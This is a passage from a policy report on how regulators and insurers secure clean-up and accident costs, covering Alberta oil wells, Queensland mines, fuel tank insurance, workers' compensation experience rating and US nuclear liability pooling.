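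Redwater gives the public a better claim than it would have in many American bankruptcies, and it gives lenders a reason to look at old wells before lending. But it helps only if the company has assets left, so it cannot replace security when those assets are worth much less than the clean-up bill.

### When a demand for security comes too late

Regulators that base deposits on a company's finances tend to require the most money when the company has the least. Alberta's old rating was a simple example. If a fall in production cut a company's deemed assets from C$12 million to C$8 million while its deemed liabilities stayed at C$10 million, the company suddenly owed a deposit of C$2 million, just as its income was shrinking.

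The new system can do the same. The AER accepts only cash and letters of credit, not surety bonds. A bank will want collateral for a letter of credit if it doubts the company's finances, so a weak company may have to tie up as much cash either way.

Whether a late demand does more harm than good depends on whether the company pays before it fails. Suppose a company has C$3 million in cash and a clean-up bill of C$10 million. Without a demand, it has a 60% chance of failing, and would have spent the cash by the time it failed. Demanding the C$3 million raises the chance of failure to 80%.

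| What the regulator does | Chance of failure | Public's loss if the company fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for nothing | 60% | C$10 million | C$6 million |
| Demands C$3 million and gets it | 80% | C$7 million | C$5.6 million |
| Demands C$3 million and gets nothing | 80% | C$10 million | C$8 million |
| Collected C$3 million years earlier | 60% | C$7 million | C$4.2 million |

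In this example, the demand is slightly better than doing nothing if the company pays, even though it causes some failures, but much worse if the company cannot pay. Under Redwater, if the company still had the C$3 million when it failed, the money would have gone to clean-up anyway, and the expected loss without a demand would have been only C$4.2 million. A late demand is most useful when a company is about to spend its cash on something else, such as paying its owners.

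Long Run went into receivership in March 2025. The Alberta Energy Regulator's *AER Designates Long Run Exploration Ltd.’s Sites to Orphan Well Association* (2026), which recounts what followed, mentions no demand for security, so the case does not prove that such demands cause defaults. But the case does count against the idea that regulators' main problem is a lack of warning. The Orphan Well Association wrote in its annual report that struggling companies are "on our radar for a long time" and that it plans for their sites in advance. If that was true of Long Run, getting the money sooner would have helped more than a better score.

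The MAGA Energy case shows how few good options a regulator has once a company is in trouble. In April 2026, the Alberta Energy Regulator (AER) ordered MAGA to suspend operations at its 581 wells because it had unpaid municipal taxes, owed money to the AER and the Orphan Well Association, and had not kept its commitments. *AER Order Suspends MAGA Energy Operations* (2026) lists what the company must do before it can resume, including meeting its clean-up quota, dealing with contaminated sites and fixing failed inspections. MAGA has to pay for this work without income from the suspended wells. Letting it continue might have kept some income flowing, but its debts could also have grown while its wells ran dry. The order may well have been justified, but MAGA was already failing to pay by the time it came.

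Regulators sometimes respond by easing their demands. For 2027, the AER has exempted small producers of dry gas from the clean-up quota because gas prices have stayed low. To qualify, a company must have a low total clean-up bill, have filed its accounts and not be in creditor protection, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator's *Industry Closure Quota for 2027* (2026). The exemption is sensible if the company recovers, but otherwise it postpones the work until there may be nobody left to do it. The relief would be safer if the AER collected more when gas prices were high.

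### Collecting the money earlier

A well sale is a good time to ask for security because the buyer has just shown that it can raise money. If the buyer does not pay the deposit on time, the AER closes the application and the seller keeps the license. Like blocking a purchase offshore, closing the application does not take money the buyer needs to run its existing wells, but it can leave a financially weak seller without the cash it hoped for.

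In 2025 most licence transfers were between existing companies with similar financial capability, and these moved about C$1.5 billion of clean-up costs for inactive and low-producing sites. The Alberta Energy Regulator (AER, 2026) collected the highest percentage of security on transfers to less capable companies, whereas in 2024 the highest percentage was on transfers to new companies. The AER now has a separate, simpler method for new companies and does not refund their security while they count as new. To make its demands more predictable, it also introduced a calculator that companies can use before they apply (*New Tool for Estimating Licence Transfer Security*, 2026), though the AER still decides the actual amount.

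Controls on transfers do not help when a company keeps its wells as they age. In November 2026, Alberta's government proposed a remedy, Bill 42, which would make companies set money aside for every well drilled after April 1, 2027. They would make a first payment of up to C$50,000, then equal annual payments for up to ten years. According to the law firm Osler's *Alberta’s New Program Announcements Signal Continued Policy Change* (2026), the money would stay with the well if it changed hands, creditors could not claim it in a bankruptcy, and the company could apply for whatever was left after restoring the land.

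Suppose a new well will cost C$120,000 to close, and its owner pays C$40,000 at the start and C$8,000 a year for ten years. If the owner goes bankrupt after five years, the fund has C$80,000, or two-thirds of the cost. The regulator did not have to predict the bankruptcy or judge the owner's record, and a careful company pays the same as a careless one.

The proposal leaves future regulations to determine how to estimate the cost and who has to pay. In Global News's *Rancher says Alberta well cleanup fund a positive step*, Amanda Bryant of the Pembina Institute said the rules should set a minimum level of security. Bill Heidecker, a rancher who leads a landowners' group, doubted that the province would enforce them, because it had not fully enforced the laws it already had. The fund would do nothing for existing wells, where the clean-up bill is largest and the money is hardest to collect.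 The AER still depends on quotas, transfer deposits and its judgment of each company for those wells.

### Queensland's discount for good performance

Before April 2019, Queensland required mining companies to give the state security for the estimated cost of restoring their mines. A company could reduce the amount by up to 30% if it met criteria that included a good environmental record.

For a mine that would cost A$100 million to restore, the full discount reduced the security to A$70 million. If a bank charged 2% a year for a guarantee, the company saved A$600,000 a year. If the company then went bankrupt without restoring the mine, the public was left A$30 million short. The Texas waiver had a more extreme version of the same flaw.

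The old system also made healthy companies tie up large bank guarantees that the state would probably never use, while the security from a failed company could fall short of the actual cleanup cost. Each guarantee covered only its own mine, so it did nothing for already abandoned mines. Queensland Treasury Corporation, the state's financing agency, reviewed the system in 2017, and the state parliament replaced it through the Mineral and Energy Resources (Financial Provisioning) Act 2018.

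Under that law, most large mines pay into a common fund. An official called the scheme manager assigns each mine a risk category, based mainly on the financial soundness of the company and sometimes its parent, along with features of the project such as how long the mine will last. The table applies the scheme's original 2019 rates to the same A$100 million mine.

| Risk category | Rate | What the company provides |
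|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.5% a year | A$500,000 a year |
| Low | 1% a year | A$1 million a year |
| Moderate | 2.75% a year | A$2.75 million a year |
| High | No contribution rate | Security for the full A$100 million |

These payments work like insurance premiums because the company does not get them back when it restores the land. A 1% rate can cover the fund's expected losses from the companies that pay it if fewer than one in 100 of them fails each year, even if the fund recovers nothing from those that do. The fund is still exposed to a single very large failure, so the scheme manager can require separate security from a corporate group whose total restoration costs are too large for the fund.

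A clean compliance record no longer earns a fixed discount, so a careful company with weak finances can pay A$2.75 million a year while a careless one with strong finances pays A$500,000. A company's conduct still affects its payment through the estimated restoration cost. If a company in the moderate category restores enough land to cut the estimate from A$100 million to A$80 million, it saves A$550,000 a year. That is a small return on A$20 million of work, so the contribution alone would persuade few companies to do it early. Queensland relies more on a separate requirement that large mines follow an approved schedule for restoring land while they operate.

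The step from moderate to high risk raises the same timing problem as in Alberta. A company whose finances worsen must suddenly replace a payment of A$2.75 million a year with A$100 million of security. A surety bond at 10% a year would cost A$10 million annually, and many sureties would refuse or ask for collateral that the company no longer has. Queensland could soften this by letting such a company build up its security over several years while still paying into the fund. The fund, and therefore the other mines that pay into it, would then carry some of the risk of a company already judged likely to fail.

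## Fuel tanks and workplace injuries: what happens when premiums follow risk

Queensland charges mining companies mainly according to their finances, so its fund provides little evidence on whether operators become safer when careless ones pay more. Insurance for fuel tanks and workplace injuries provides better evidence because leaks and injuries are common enough to count, and researchers have compared how often they occurred before and after premiums began to depend on risk.

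### Why tank owners need cover

Most underground fuel tanks in the United States are at gas stations. Before 1990, nearly all of them were single-walled and made of bare steel, which rusts. Fuel from a leaking tank can spread through groundwater and contaminate drinking water. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) put the typical cost of cleaning up a small leak in the early to mid-1990s at $60,000 to $100,000. A serious leak could easily cost more than a small station would ever earn, so many owners were judgment-proof.

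In 1984, Congress told the EPA to regulate the tanks. The EPA's 1988 rules require most owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Owners can comply by, for example, joining a state fund, buying insurance or passing a financial test (EPA 2024). If a policy covers only claims made while it is in force, the insurer must allow another six months after it ends for reporting claims. This narrows the gap that Boyd warned about in such policies.

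Private insurance was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, and gas stations protested that the rules would put many of them out of business. In response, many states set up their own funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year for each tank, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered most of the rest. The fee was the same for a new double-walled tank as for a rusting one beside a well. Since drivers paid most of the bill, almost every owner joined.

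These funds created a moral hazard. An owner who spent money on a safer tank than the law required got nothing back from the fund, which would pay for a leak either way.

The funds did have one record-based condition, which was that owners were supposed to comply with the federal technical standards to qualify, but officials seldom enforced it. William Foskett of the EPA told Yin and colleagues that owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and that withholding it would delay the clean-up. "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice", he wrote. A fund that checks compliance only after a leak will usually have to choose between enforcing its rules and paying for a prompt clean-up, so it makes more sense to check before granting cover.

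State funds are still common. EPA guidance covers 40 states that continue to pay for leaks their funds have taken on, and EPA's *State Financial Assurance Funds* reports that state funds spent about $10 billion on clean-ups between 2002 and early 2021.

### How insurers price a tank

Private insurers charge much more for some tanks than others. The table shows what Zurich, a large insurer, charged per tank per year in 2004 for $1 million of cover.

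| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 11–15 years | $500–700 | $320–356 |
| 21–25 years | $1,100–1,380 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

These prices give owners a reason to replace old tanks early. For three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old, the premium could be $4,140 a year. Three new ones would cost $852 to insure, about $3,300 less. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing the tanks a year sooner costs the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, so the owner saves money overall. Under a flat-fee fund, the same owner would save the $2,700 by waiting.

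Lower premiums would also more than cover the extra cost of a better tank. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one but would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, at present value.

Past leaks affected premiums much less. Zurich charged 10% more for a previous leak if the claim was closed and 20% more if it was still open. For the station with three old tanks, that is $414 to $828 a year, so its owner could save four to eight times as much by replacing the tanks as by having no past leaks.

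### What happened in Michigan

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical state funds for fuel tank owners in 1988 and 1989. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund. Michigan would have needed another $234 million to do the same, and its legislature instead closed the fund to new claims. From July 1995, Michigan tank owners had to get coverage in the private market.

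Yin and colleagues used this change to test whether pricing by risk reduces leaks. They followed about 236,000 tanks at stations and other sites in the three states from 1990 to 2003, including sites that closed. Firms had little choice between public and private insurance, since nearly all used the state fund while it existed and none in Michigan could use it for new claims afterward. This made the two types of insurance easier to compare than usual, because careful firms may otherwise prefer one and careless firms the other.

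| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against rust by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that means roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

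That estimate may be too high. Michigan started with more leaks, and its long-running stations had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, so it had more to gain from the federal deadline. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as in Indiana or Illinois, it would have had only 1,600 to 2,000 more leaks over the eight years than it did. This is still a large effect, worth $200 million to $250 million.

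About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. They closed more of their tanks than similar stations in the other states, and their number of old tanks per station held steady while it rose elsewhere. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not close a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones that closed had been more likely to leak. Risk-based premiums seem to have pushed out the worst stations without increasing total station closures, whereas compulsory bonds in Texas caused a clear jump in closures.

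The main limitation is that only one state switched. The study's standard errors account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for some other change in Michigan around 1995. Yin and colleagues could not identify a plausible one, and they asked researchers to repeat the study in nine other states that had since closed their funds. Besides varying the price, private insurers often refused to cover substandard tanks and encouraged owners to use particular maintenance firms. The study measures the combined effect of these practices.

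The study is also mainly a test of pricing by equipment. A tank's age and construction are leading indicators, meaning signs of safety that an insurer can measure before any accident. Premiums based on them resemble New Mexico's bonds for idle wells more than its higher bonds for companies that neglect spills. The study is therefore good evidence that operators respond when greater risk raises the cost of their security, but much weaker evidence for charging them according to their past conduct.

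### How experience rating works

Workers' compensation is a more direct test of charging for past accidents. This insurance pays for medical care and lost wages when employees are hurt at work, and most American and Canadian employers must have it. Under experience rating, an employer's premium depends partly on its own past claims.

The insurer has to decide how much those claims reveal. A bad year may mean that the workplace is dangerous, or just that someone was unlucky. The standard solution is to combine the employer's own rate with the average for its class, meaning employers in the same line of work:

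rate = Z × own claims rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z is the weight, or credibility, given to the employer's own record. In the simplest version, Z = n / (n + K), where n is the amount of experience in that record, such as the total years worked by all employees, and K is a constant. The insurer uses a larger K when luck explains more of the difference between employers.

Suppose a firm has n = 100 and K is 300. Its own claims cost $4 for every $100 of payroll, and the class average is $2. Z is 100/(100 + 300), or 0.25, so the firm's rate is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = $2.50. Its claims cost twice the class average, but its rate is only 25% above average. The next table shows the same calculation for firms of other sizes.

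| Amount of experience (n) | Weight on own record (Z) | Rate per $100 of payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | $2.06 |
| 100 | 25% | $2.50 |
| 2,700 | 90% | $3.80 |

Small firms' records count for little because they contain so few accidents. If the average workplace has one claim a year for every 50 workers, an average firm with five workers has about a 74% chance of no claims in three years. If it were twice as dangerous, it would still have a 55% chance. With 500 workers, the average firm would expect 30 claims in the same period and the more dangerous one 60, so the insurer could easily tell them apart.

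How much a firm's safety record affects its premium depends on more than its number of workers. Washington L&I, the state's workers' compensation agency, explains that a firm with many employees in low-risk jobs still has low expected losses, so its good record gets less weight.

Even with a low weight, one claim can hurt a small firm. If the firm with n = 10 has one costly accident that pushes its own rate to $40, the formula raises its premium rate from $1.94 to $3.23. California reduces this effect by counting each claim only up to a limit that varies by employer, and it excludes the smallest employers from experience rating. The *California Workers’ Compensation Experience Rating Plan—1995* (2024), from the state's insurance rating bureau (WCIRB), set the threshold to qualify at $10,400 in expected losses as of September 2024.

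These rules protect small employers from bad luck, but they also remove much of the reward for care.

### Whether rated employers have fewer injuries

The evidence suggests a modest fall in claims. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines California employers. It was written for the WCIRB, which has an interest in the answer because it runs the rating system.

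The study first compared 5,309 employers that had just become large enough for a rating with 2,644 just below the threshold. Claims fell by 17% more among the newly rated employers in the first year. But the difference is not statistically significant, and given the study's standard error, the data are consistent with anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise.

The second comparison is more convincing. California expresses each employer's rating as a percentage of the average, so a firm at 120% has had worse claims than its peers and pays about 20% more. Zhang and colleagues compared 14,757 employers whose rating had risen from below 100% to above it with about 226,000 others. Ratings in the first group rose by an average of 34 percentage points, which adds $6,800 a year to a basic premium of $20,000. Their claims relative to payroll then fell by 3% more than the comparison group's in the first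 year, 5% more in the second and 8% more in the third.

An employer whose rating has just worsened has usually had an unlucky year, so its claims will probably fall afterward whatever it does. California leaves a one-year gap between the claims it counts and the rating they produce. To allow for the expected fall, the researchers sensibly measured the change in claims from the gap year instead of the bad year.

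A harder problem is that the bad year may have made managers more careful. If three workers fall off a roof, an employer may buy harnesses whether or not its premium goes up. Most of the comparison firms had no such year, so some of the 3% to 8% could be a response to the injuries rather than to higher premiums.

The response also varied by employer size and industry. Medium-sized employers, with payrolls between $360,000 and $880,000, had 8% fewer claims over the three years than similar firms whose ratings had not crossed 100%. The effect on smaller employers was 2% and was not statistically significant. Construction firms had 15% fewer claims by the third year, possibly because a rating above a certain level can disqualify them from bidding on some projects. A bad record can therefore lose them work as well as money. Offshore operators would face a similar penalty if regulators barred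 unsafe ones from buying more leases.

Another California study, by the research organization RAND, also compared employers on either side of the threshold. It found that losses fell by 6% to 9% among businesses that became rated, according to WorkCompCentral. An early presentation of the work, *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012), gave a higher range of 8% to 16%.

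They also found that a $10,000 claim raised premiums by about 16% for employers that the law required insurers to rate, but by only 0.5% for unrated employers. A regulator that requires small operators to buy insurance therefore cannot assume that insurers will charge the careless ones more, at least when insurers can judge them only by past claims.

Canadian results are less encouraging. British Columbia introduced a modest form of experience rating in 1986. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) found fewer claims for medical care alone and for short absences, but no change in the cost of most types of claim.

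Ontario greatly strengthened its system in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms there from 1998 to 2007 and found that several kinds of claim fell after the change. But these declines were in line with longer trends, and the reform applied to every firm, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* page summarizes a later comparison of Ontario and British Columbia, which found that claims fell further in Ontario but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia.

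The wider literature has similar weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues judge that earlier research tends to support an effect of experience rating on safety but is not always conclusive (they cite the systematic review by Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*). Most of the studies they read used industry-wide or statewide totals, which cannot show how individual employers responded.

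Dutch research on disability insurance also finds that employers respond to these charges. The Netherlands stopped experience rating for small firms in 2003 and 2004. *Assessing the Effects of Disability Insurance Experience Rating* (2016) estimates that the number of their workers going onto disability benefits then rose by about 7%, while the number leaving fell by 12%. But *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick-Listed Workers?* (2025) reports that researchers found no effect when the government brought the ratings back in 2008. This may be because employers already had to pay two years of sick pay by then. These studies provide little evidence about accidents because they measure who receives benefits, which employers can influence by finding lighter work for someone who is ill.

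### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

An employer can lower its rating by preventing injuries or by keeping them out of its record. Researchers usually measure claims, which fall in both cases. The measured effects are small enough that concealment could explain them. If rating an employer leads it to hide one claim in 12, its claims will fall by about 8% even if no one is safer.

An employer can save money by hiding a small claim. Neuhauser and colleagues give an example in which a $3,700 claim costs a small employer $12,000 in higher premiums over three years. An employer that paid the $3,700 itself and reported nothing would save $8,300. This example may be extreme, because by their own average a $10,000 claim would add only about $3,700 over three years to a premium of $8,000. At that rate, the employer would save money by reporting the claim.

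Employers can keep an injury off the record in many ways. Injured Workers Online, an advocacy site, describes employers who ask an injured worker to take sick days, claim on a private disability plan or stay on the payroll without filing a claim. Some of these arrangements are legal and may suit the worker. In Washington State, a firm can keep its discount for having no wage-loss claims by continuing to pay an injured employee's salary. The worker is no worse off, but the record makes the workplace look safer than it is.

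Employers can also reduce the cost of the claims they report by bringing injured workers back early on lighter duties or disputing what the workers are owed. The Institute for Work & Health concluded that experience rating in Ontario seems to encourage employers to manage claims and accommodate injured workers more than to prevent injuries. In British Columbia, the claims that fell were minor ones. This could be because employers concealed them, since minor claims are the easiest to hide, or because employers prevented minor injuries but not serious ones.

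Evidence from California counts against concealment as the whole explanation. If employers hide mostly small claims, the average cost of the remaining claims should rise. For example, if a group of firms has 90 injuries that cost $1,000 each and ten that cost $50,000 each, the average is $5,900. If the firms hide 20 of the small ones, the average rises to $7,125. Neuhauser and colleagues found no change in the average cost per claim after firms became rated, and concluded that the firms really had become safer. This is a useful check, but the average could also stay the same if employers hid small claims and fought large ones.

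The other evidence against concealment is that serious claims fell more than minor ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, claims involving lost work time were 11% lower by the third year, compared with 8% for all claims. An injury that keeps someone at home for a month is harder to hide than a minor one. But the researchers did not examine concealment closely, and an employer that quickly finds light work for an injured person can turn a lost-time claim into a medical-only one.

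Nobody knows how many claims employers suppress. According to the Institute for Work & Health, no jurisdiction has a systematic way to identify them all, and most rely on workers to complain or claims officers to become suspicious. The California evidence suggests that safety did improve, but probably by less than claims fell.

Employers can also improve their records by hiring selectively. The 2025 Dutch paper lists this as a risk of experience-rated disability insurance, because a firm can reduce its expected claims by avoiding applicants who seem likely to become ill.

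### Making concealment harder and less profitable

Tank owners could hide leaks too, but Yin and colleagues give good reasons to think that few do. In the 1990s, inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites in Michigan and Illinois each year, partly to look for unreported leaks. The state requires a site test when an owner removes a tank, and prospective buyers of a station usually test the soil. Evidence of a leak stays in the ground for years, so a leak is harder to hide than an injury that heals, such as a sprained wrist.

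The penalty for failing to report a suspected leak is also far larger than the gain. Owners face federal penalties of $11,000 a day, while the station with three old tanks would pay at most $828 a year more after a leak. One day's penalty equals about 13 years of that increase. The insurer also pays for the clean-up if the owner reports promptly.

Regulators would find it difficult to copy this for workplace injuries by raising fines alone. If an employer can save $8,300 by hiding a claim and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must be more than $83,000 to deter it. A small firm may not have that much. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) similarly note in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms with fuel tanks can escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. If the regulator raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of about $17,000 would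 be enough.

Tank insurers can also cancel the cover of an owner who concealed an earlier leak. That may deter concealment, but it leaves the clean-up to someone who may be unable to pay. Where the cover exists to protect the public, it would be better for the insurer to pay and then recover the money from the owner.

Collecting reports from someone other than the employer can help detect more injuries. Newfoundland and Labrador uses a financial incentive to get prompt medical reports of workplace injuries. The Institute for Work & Health says these reports often arrive before the worker's own claim, and that this probably discourages employers from suppressing claims. A regulator of wells or platforms could similarly take reports directly from contractors and workers.

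Regulators can also reduce the reward for hiding minor incidents. California excludes the first $250 of every claim from the rating, which the WCIRB says removes any incentive to hide small or first-aid claims. Counting only serious injuries would make concealment even harder, but serious injuries are rarer, so each employer's record would contain even less information.

An independent inspector can find a missing guard rail before anyone falls. In California, a rating of 125% or more may trigger a state safety inspection. This sends inspectors to firms with many reported injuries, but it also gives those firms another reason not to report them. Inspectors should therefore also visit some randomly chosen firms with clean records.

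The insurer can then base part of the premium on the precautions that inspectors find. An employer would gain less by hiding injuries, because it would still pay more for unsafe machinery. A small firm could also earn a discount immediately, without waiting many years for its claims record to become credible.

Risk-based premiums work only if the precautions they reward reduce accidents. For fuel tanks, the connection is physical and well established. An engineering study of several hundred sites in California, cited by Yin and colleagues, found that more than 75% of leaks were in tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Workplace safety depends more on training and supervision, which are harder to see. An employer may also tidy up before an inspection or buy whatever equipment earns a discount. Insurers should regularly check whether firms with high inspection scores go on to have fewer serious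 injuries, and stop giving discounts for precautions that make no difference.

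## Nuclear plants: rating safety when accidents are rare

Insurers can learn from many cases of leaking tanks and injured workers, but from very few nuclear accidents. The worst in the United States, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost liability insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. A plant could have a clean loss record right up to an accident as severe as Fukushima.

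### Ten years without an accident

Suppose plant A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and plant B has a 1 in 100 chance. An insurer is looking at one of them, does not know which, and starts at even odds. The plant then runs for ten years without an accident. The probability of that is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, at plant A and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, at plant B. The insurer's confidence that it is insuring plant A becomes

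0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904) = 0.52

Ten years without an accident raise the probability that a plant is the safer of the two only from 50% to 52%, even though the other is ten times as dangerous. Reaching 90% would take about 243 accident-free years. The credibility formula for workplace injuries would give a ten-year record almost no weight.

An accident would be much better evidence. If the plant had one in its first year, the insurer could be 91% confident that it was plant B, but by then the insurer would already be paying the claims.

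Real reactors are probably safer than either plant. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage (damage to the reactor's fuel) at 5% over ten years. If that figure covers all 94 reactors operating in 2020, the average reactor's chance is roughly 1 in 18,000 a year. A reactor ten times as dangerous would still have a better than 99% chance of avoiding core damage for a decade. The report concludes that insurers cannot calculate premiums from past losses and have to rely on judgment.

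### Warnings that come more often

That judgment needs leading indicators that are common enough to count. Suppose plants like A average one unplanned shutdown a year and plants like B average three. An inspector who starts at even odds and sees eight shutdowns in three years can be 94% confident that the plant is like B. Three years of shutdown data are far more useful for telling the two types apart than ten years without a meltdown.

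The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes safety indicators for each plant. Its *3Q/2008 ROP Performance Indicators Summary* includes unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, safety system failures, coolant leaks and performance in emergency drills. The NRC combines these indicators with inspections that focus on the areas most important to risk (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2020).

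There have been too few meltdowns to check whether plants with more shutdowns have more of them, whereas researchers could check that old steel fuel tanks leaked more often. Engineers instead estimate the chance of core damage from the chances that pumps, power supplies and other components will fail. They can use these models to show why a broken emergency generator matters more than a leaking roof, but they can also miss a combination of failures that nobody thought of. If every unplanned shutdown counts against a plant, its operators may also hesitate to shut down when they should.

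The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster was the worst American offshore drilling accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated it, lists 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico from 1996 to 2009. BP companies and Apache had five each, so the count alone would not have singled out BP. A rate per well drilled might have given a different result.

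A survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the explosion found that 46% thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the reviewers also found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". An insurer that received the survey would have been warned, but would have had to decide how much weight to give the warning against the reassuring answers.

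The commission also reports that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. This is a good reason to rate each site as well as the company that runs it.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to guarantee some money for victims and to persuade private companies to enter an industry in which one accident might ruin them. The act requires owners of large reactors to have two layers of cover for harm to the public, and it limits their liability. A separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule requires them to insure the clean-up of the plant itself. The table uses July 2025 figures from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

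| Cover | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance for harm to the public | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Shared payment if the harm exceeds $500 million | The owners of all 95 participating reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge if that is not enough | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
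| Property insurance for clean-up at the plant | The owners' mutual insurer | At least $1.06 billion per site |

The first two layers provide about $15.5 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress has committed to considering further help for victims but has not promised an amount. The act now runs until the end of 2065.

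American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which manages the pool, issues all the primary policies. The law requires owners of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as the private market offers on reasonable terms. This requirement started at $60 million and rises when ANI's members offer more. After a severe release of radiation, the insurers and the owner waive most of their legal defenses, and victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

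The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident too large for the first. Claims from Three Mile Island were far below the $140 million of cover that private insurers then had available. The law also spreads out the payments. In 2020 an owner could owe up to $137.6 million per reactor for one accident but no more than $20.5 million of it in any year, so collecting the full amount would have taken almost seven years.

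Some owners might be unable to pay. Riverkeeper (2011), an environmental group, warned that taxpayers could bear the cost if the subsidiaries that own plants could not meet their obligations. It also criticized the NRC for not requiring parent companies to guarantee the money for safe operation and decommissioning. ANI covers up to $30 million of unpaid shares after one accident, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, but that is less than a fifth of what a single reactor can now owe.

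The property insurance comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer. The NRC began to require this cover after Three Mile Island. The clean-up there took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what liability insurers spent. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member ten times its annual premium. AM Best, which rates insurers, notes that NEIL has never used this power and that members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral.

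These required amounts can depend on how much damage an accident could do, but not on how safely the operator runs the plant. In 2016 the NRC let Vermont Yankee cut its property insurance from $1.06 billion to $50 million because the plant had shut down permanently more than 15 months earlier, according to VTDigger's *Feds allow big drop in Vermont Yankee insurance* (2016).

### Why owners watch one another

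Suppose an accident does $5 billion of harm to the public. The primary insurance pays $500 million, and the owners split the other $4.5 billion equally among the 95 reactors, at about $47 million each. The share is the same for the reactor that had the accident as for the best-run reactor in the country.

This gives the careless owner less incentive to improve safety than its competitors have to demand it. If plant B could reduce its yearly chance of such an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, its expected share would fall by about $430,000 a year, while the expected shares of the other 94 reactors would fall by $40 million in total. If the improvement cost $5 million a year, the saving on the shared payment would not justify the expense for plant B's owner, but the other owners would have a strong reason to insist on it.

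None of them would gain much by acting alone, though, because an owner with one other reactor would also save only $430,000. They need a common organization that can inspect plants and put pressure on the bad ones. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the early 2010s its inspections lasted five to six weeks and covered each site every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The inspectors include employees of other plants, who can spot problems that the plant's own staff have overlooked and take good ideas back to their own plants, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*.

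Owners probably cooperate more to keep the support of the public and the government than to avoid the shared payment. The oil spill commission argues that aviation and nuclear power became safer mainly because the public and the government would not have let them continue if they had many accidents. The claims from Three Mile Island were too small to trigger the second layer, but the accident helped stop the American industry from expanding for three decades. Owners who wanted to build another reactor therefore lost far more than a share of the claims.

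Mutual liability also works better in a small industry. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that only 26 utilities owned the American plants, on 66 sites, while the oil industry has many more companies and more varied technology. With 1,000 participants, each would owe a much smaller share of the cost of the same accident and would know less about the others. Anyone proposing to copy the nuclear model for AI developers has to consider how many developers there are and how similar they are. But a small group has less money to pool, and every reactor that closes and leaves the program takes up to $158 million out of the second layer.

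### What the insurers charge for

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants, partly to gather information for setting premiums. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as a supplement to those by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the premium for primary insurance depends on the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, so a well-run reactor near a city can cost more to insure than a badly run one in the countryside. ANI assesses operating history by looking at radioactive releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events. It compares each reactor with all the others it insures and applies a credit or a charge.

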